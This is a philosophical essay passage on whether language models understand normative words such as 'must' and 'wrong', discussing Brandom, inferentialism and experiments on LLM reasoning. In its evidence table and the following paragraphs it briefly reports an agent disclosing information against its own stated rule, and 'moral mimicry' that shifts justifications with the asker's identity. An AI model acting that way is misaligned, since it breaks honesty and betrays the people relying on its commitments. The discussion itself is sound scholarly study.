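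This reply raises a problem for moral words. Two people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong seem to mean the same thing by "wrong", or they would not be disagreeing. Someone who says that an act is wrong but that nobody has any reason to avoid it seems to be using the word differently. Unless we can distinguish these cases, every moral disagreement could turn out to be a difference in meaning.

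Arai and Tsugawa look for the source of a model's norms in human feedback. After the initial training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards people's preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction, like correcting a speaker who has misused a word.

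Brandom rejects attempts to reduce norms to regular behaviour because they lose the distinction between "what is done and what is correct or ought to be done". Arai and Tsugawa answer that players inside a language game follow norms, while an outside observer can describe the same activity as a set of dispositions. This may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that human feedback supplies the right norms. Chat training probably caused the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. A model that answers "no" to both a question and its reverse has not learned to use "should" better, yet its habit would count as correct if whatever the feedback rewards is correct.

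They also name four tensions with their own proposal:

- Brandom distinguishes creatures that reason with concepts from those that merely sense, and it remains open whether models belong to the first group.
- His theory works with whole claims, while models compute with continuous vectors. It is hard to say what a model has committed itself to unless something in it corresponds to a claim.
- Critics say that Brandom gives too much weight to assertions. This matters for normative words, because "you must leave" is often an order and "you may go" often grants permission.
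- Brandom holds that the world itself has a conceptual structure, whereas Arai and Tsugawa think that models tell us nothing about the structure of the world.

### Answering for what you say

Other philosophers use Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from his view that asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is made of aluminium, and act accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to get out, does not grasp what the sentence means.

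Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything, because only a moral agent can be responsible for an assertion and machines are not moral agents. They deny that machines are moral agents because they think responsibility makes sense only where we can imagine remorse and punishment, which we recognise through faces and bodies. They accept that this reason is controversial, but their main argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not moral agents, however it is reached.

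The inference from moral agency to assertion seems too quick. A four-year-old who says "you mustn't hit" is not fully morally responsible for anything, but most people would agree that the child at least partly understands "mustn't". If understanding and responsibility both come in degrees, a system with little responsibility could still have some understanding.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends an article that makes a related objection. Sambrotta says the article mainly distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as the rule requires. On this view, adults who correct a child treat the child as answerable for what it said, whereas training a model, even with human feedback, only adjusts it to reproduce statistical regularities. The article therefore regards a chatbot's statements as simulated assertions. Sambrotta proposes calling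 them "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but nobody takes on the commitment that an assertion involves.

One alternative Sambrotta considers is that chatbots assert things on somebody's behalf, as a spokesperson does, but usually no clear person or company takes responsibility for the content. Another is that they resemble young children who are partway to asserting things. Sambrotta rejects this because models respond to "statistical norms governing token co-occurrence" and not to norms of inference.

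This last reason is partly an empirical claim about conformity, and there is fairly good evidence against it. In Ozeki and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o usually drew the right inferences with "must" and "may", even when the verbs were invented. A system that learns by statistical methods can still become sensitive to which inferences are valid.

According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models contribute outputs to human practices but do not keep track of who has committed themselves to what. Similarly, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models use language appropriately but denies that they take part in normative practices, because Brandom's theory requires an agent that can make commitments and take responsibility for them.

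Marchettoni (2025), also drawing on Brandom, argues that an AI system can count as a participant in reasoning if it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs. Marchettoni and Sambrotta disagree mainly about what giving reasons requires. If it requires only making the right moves, experiments can test for it. For example, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examines one answer from Claude Sonnet about banning AI partners to see whether the model is giving reasons by Brandom's standard. By that standard, a speaker whose claims turn out to be incompatible must repair or withdraw one. A single answer is little evidence, but researchers could easily run similar tests on thousands of conversations.

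Sambrotta argues that no output from a model, and so no experiment on it, could show that it is committed to what it writes, because commitment depends partly on other people. Sparrow and Flenady illustrate this with Brandom's example of a chess player, who counts as good only if people with the authority to judge recognise them as good. Similarly, whether a model can be committed to what it writes may depend on whether people could sensibly hold it to its words.

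### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models use words with meaning at all. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to fix what they mean on a particular occasion, and that models have no such intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They say the meaning of modals also depends on context, so "You must go" can express a legal duty, a moral one or just good advice.

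Part of their evidence that models lack intentions is that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true of the starting embedding but not of the hidden states, which change with the surrounding text. The question is also more testable than they suggest, because they describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to what a speaker does, and activation patching can test for such connections. Liga and colleagues found that small models represent whether a case is moral and that this information slightly affects the models' verdicts. This falls well short of showing an intention, but it counts against the view that a model has nothing inside it to distinguish a moral "must" from a prudential one.

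Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that conceptual role, the way a word is used in inferences, cannot give a model's words meaning. Even if a model always followed the logical rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and each of A and B from "A and B", they deny that it would mean "and". An electronic AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has the same structure, but nobody thinks it makes statements. The rules give the meaning of "and" only if A and B are already meaningful claims.

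The same problem arises for the square of opposition formed by "must" and "may". "All" and "some" form a similar square, and so do "certain" and "possible", so a model could reproduce the pattern without representing obligation. Other inferences help tell these words apart. "It is certain that she will pay" implies that she will pay, while "she is obliged to pay" does not, because people sometimes break their obligations. Obligation is also linked to blame, excuses and action, and each link rules out some other interpretations.

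Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that structure alone never rules out every alternative interpretation of the words. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. They argue that a model trained on text with the same statistics would end up with the same weights, so its outputs cannot depend on what the words mean. An inferentialist would deny that this case is possible for normative words. If people in that community used "must" to mean "may", they would draw different inferences with it, so their text would have different statistics.

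Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that people in such disputes conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. Leighton builds on philosopher Huw Price's distinction between representing by tracking the environment and representing through a role in inference. This distinction helps here because lacking eyes is a more obvious obstacle to meaning "bat" than to meaning "permissible".

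Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots are useful because readers give their outputs an "ersatz meaning", pretending that a competent speaker produced them. If they are right, the experiments do not show what models mean by "must". The results about conformity would still hold, because an inference test needs only a pattern in the answers that readers can interpret.

### Which results bear on which claim

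The table separates what some of the earlier results imply about conformity from what they imply about commitment.

| Result | Conformity | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ozeki and colleagues' inferences with invented verbs | evidence for | no direct bearing |
| Schröder and colleagues' edited scenarios | evidence against, for the older models they tested | no direct bearing |
| Park and colleagues' people who could not meet an obligation | some evidence that "must" alone does not fix the answer | no direct bearing |
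| Henselmans and colleagues' questions about verdicts | weak evidence for | shows some of the right moves, but not that anyone can hold the model to them |
| Libert and colleagues' agent that disclosed information after its reasons lapsed | evidence against | evidence against, if commitment requires giving up unsupported claims |
| Reblitz-Richardson's directions for moral foundations | weak evidence, since a model can detect moral content without reasoning about it | no direct bearing |

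Yu and colleagues cite two more findings of this kind. Some models show "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles they endorse and their judgments of particular cases. Others show "moral mimicry", in which a model's justifications change with the apparent identity of the person asking. Both count against conformity, because endorsing a principle licenses inferences about the cases it covers. They are weaker evidence about commitment. We call people hypocrites because they are answerable for the principles they profess, so a speaker can be bound by a principle and still fail to follow it.

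Most of the evidence concerns text, but the child and the burning house show that conformity should include action. Current models also work as agents that send messages and change files. Researchers could check whether an agent that writes "I must not disclose this" then discloses it. This would test the move from language into action more directly than a questionnaire does.

### Errors and slips

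People also make mistakes with normative words and conditionals. Most fail the abstract version of the Wason task, and their beliefs affect whether they judge an argument valid. We usually put such mistakes down to haste or a confusing question, and rarely conclude that people don't know what "if" means. Anyone who excuses people in this way needs a reason not to excuse models for similar mistakes.

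Some people credit language models with human-like capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace this dispute to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Experiments will not resolve all of these disagreements, but they can help to determine whether a particular error is a slip or reflects missing competence, because a slip should mostly disappear once whatever interfered with the model's performance is removed.

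The yes-no biases Huang found look like slips in this sense, since the models gave fairly stable judgments when they could rate the options or answer freely. GPT-4o-mini's approval of releasing people who were rightly convicted is harder to dismiss as a slip, because neither a yes-or-no format nor odd wording can explain it. Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to ignore negation in the Wason task is a less clear case, because people do this too. The reasoning models that avoided this error may have done so because they had more time to think or because further training gave them a skill that Llama lacks.

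Removing an obstacle can also teach the model something new. Several studies gave models worked examples, and better answers afterwards do not show that the model already knew how to use the word. A fairer check would be to ask a neutral question, such as "Does that follow?", after every answer, right or wrong. A competent speaker who had slipped would tend to correct the wrong answers and keep the right ones, while a model that gives way to any challenge would change both.

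A model can also give right answers without being competent, just as a competent model can give wrong ones. This is the facsimile problem. If every success counts as evidence of competence and every failure as a slip, no result could refute the claim that the model is competent.

### When associations amount to a role

Sambrotta's 2023 paper quotes the inferentialist Jaroslav Peregrin, who wrote that any web of relationships among linguistic items gives them roles that we may regard as their meanings. This seems to remove the distinction between surface relatedness and inferential competence. If a model has learned enough associations for "wrong", perhaps it needs nothing further to grasp the word's meaning.

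Whether a web of relationships gives words an inferential role depends more on the kind of relationship than on the number. A web that records only the similarity of each pair of words, such as their cosine similarity, gives words a role of some sort, but not an inferential one. Similarity has no direction, so however many words the web contains, its links cannot show that "must" implies "may" but not the reverse. They also cannot show that "permitted" and "forbidden" are incompatible.

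A language model learns more than similarity between words. It predicts what comes next from all the preceding text, and its predictions can depend on word order and on words such as "not". It can therefore give "yes" a high probability when someone asks whether "may" follows from "must", and a low probability when someone asks whether "must" follows from "may". In principle, such predictions could reproduce any inference that people express in text. So the fact that a model learned from co-occurrence does not show that it lacks inferential competence.

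Not every strong association should count as part of a word's role, though. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah's encoder placed tweets about betrayal near tweets about subversion partly because both mentioned Obama and protests. A competent speaker would judge that breaking a promise to a friend is a betrayal whether or not a politician is mentioned. Haas and colleagues propose swapping relevant and irrelevant details, which could show which links a model treats as part of the concept. If changing the politician's name alters the verdict as much as removing the broken promise does, the model has learned an association with betrayal rather than what makes something a betrayal.
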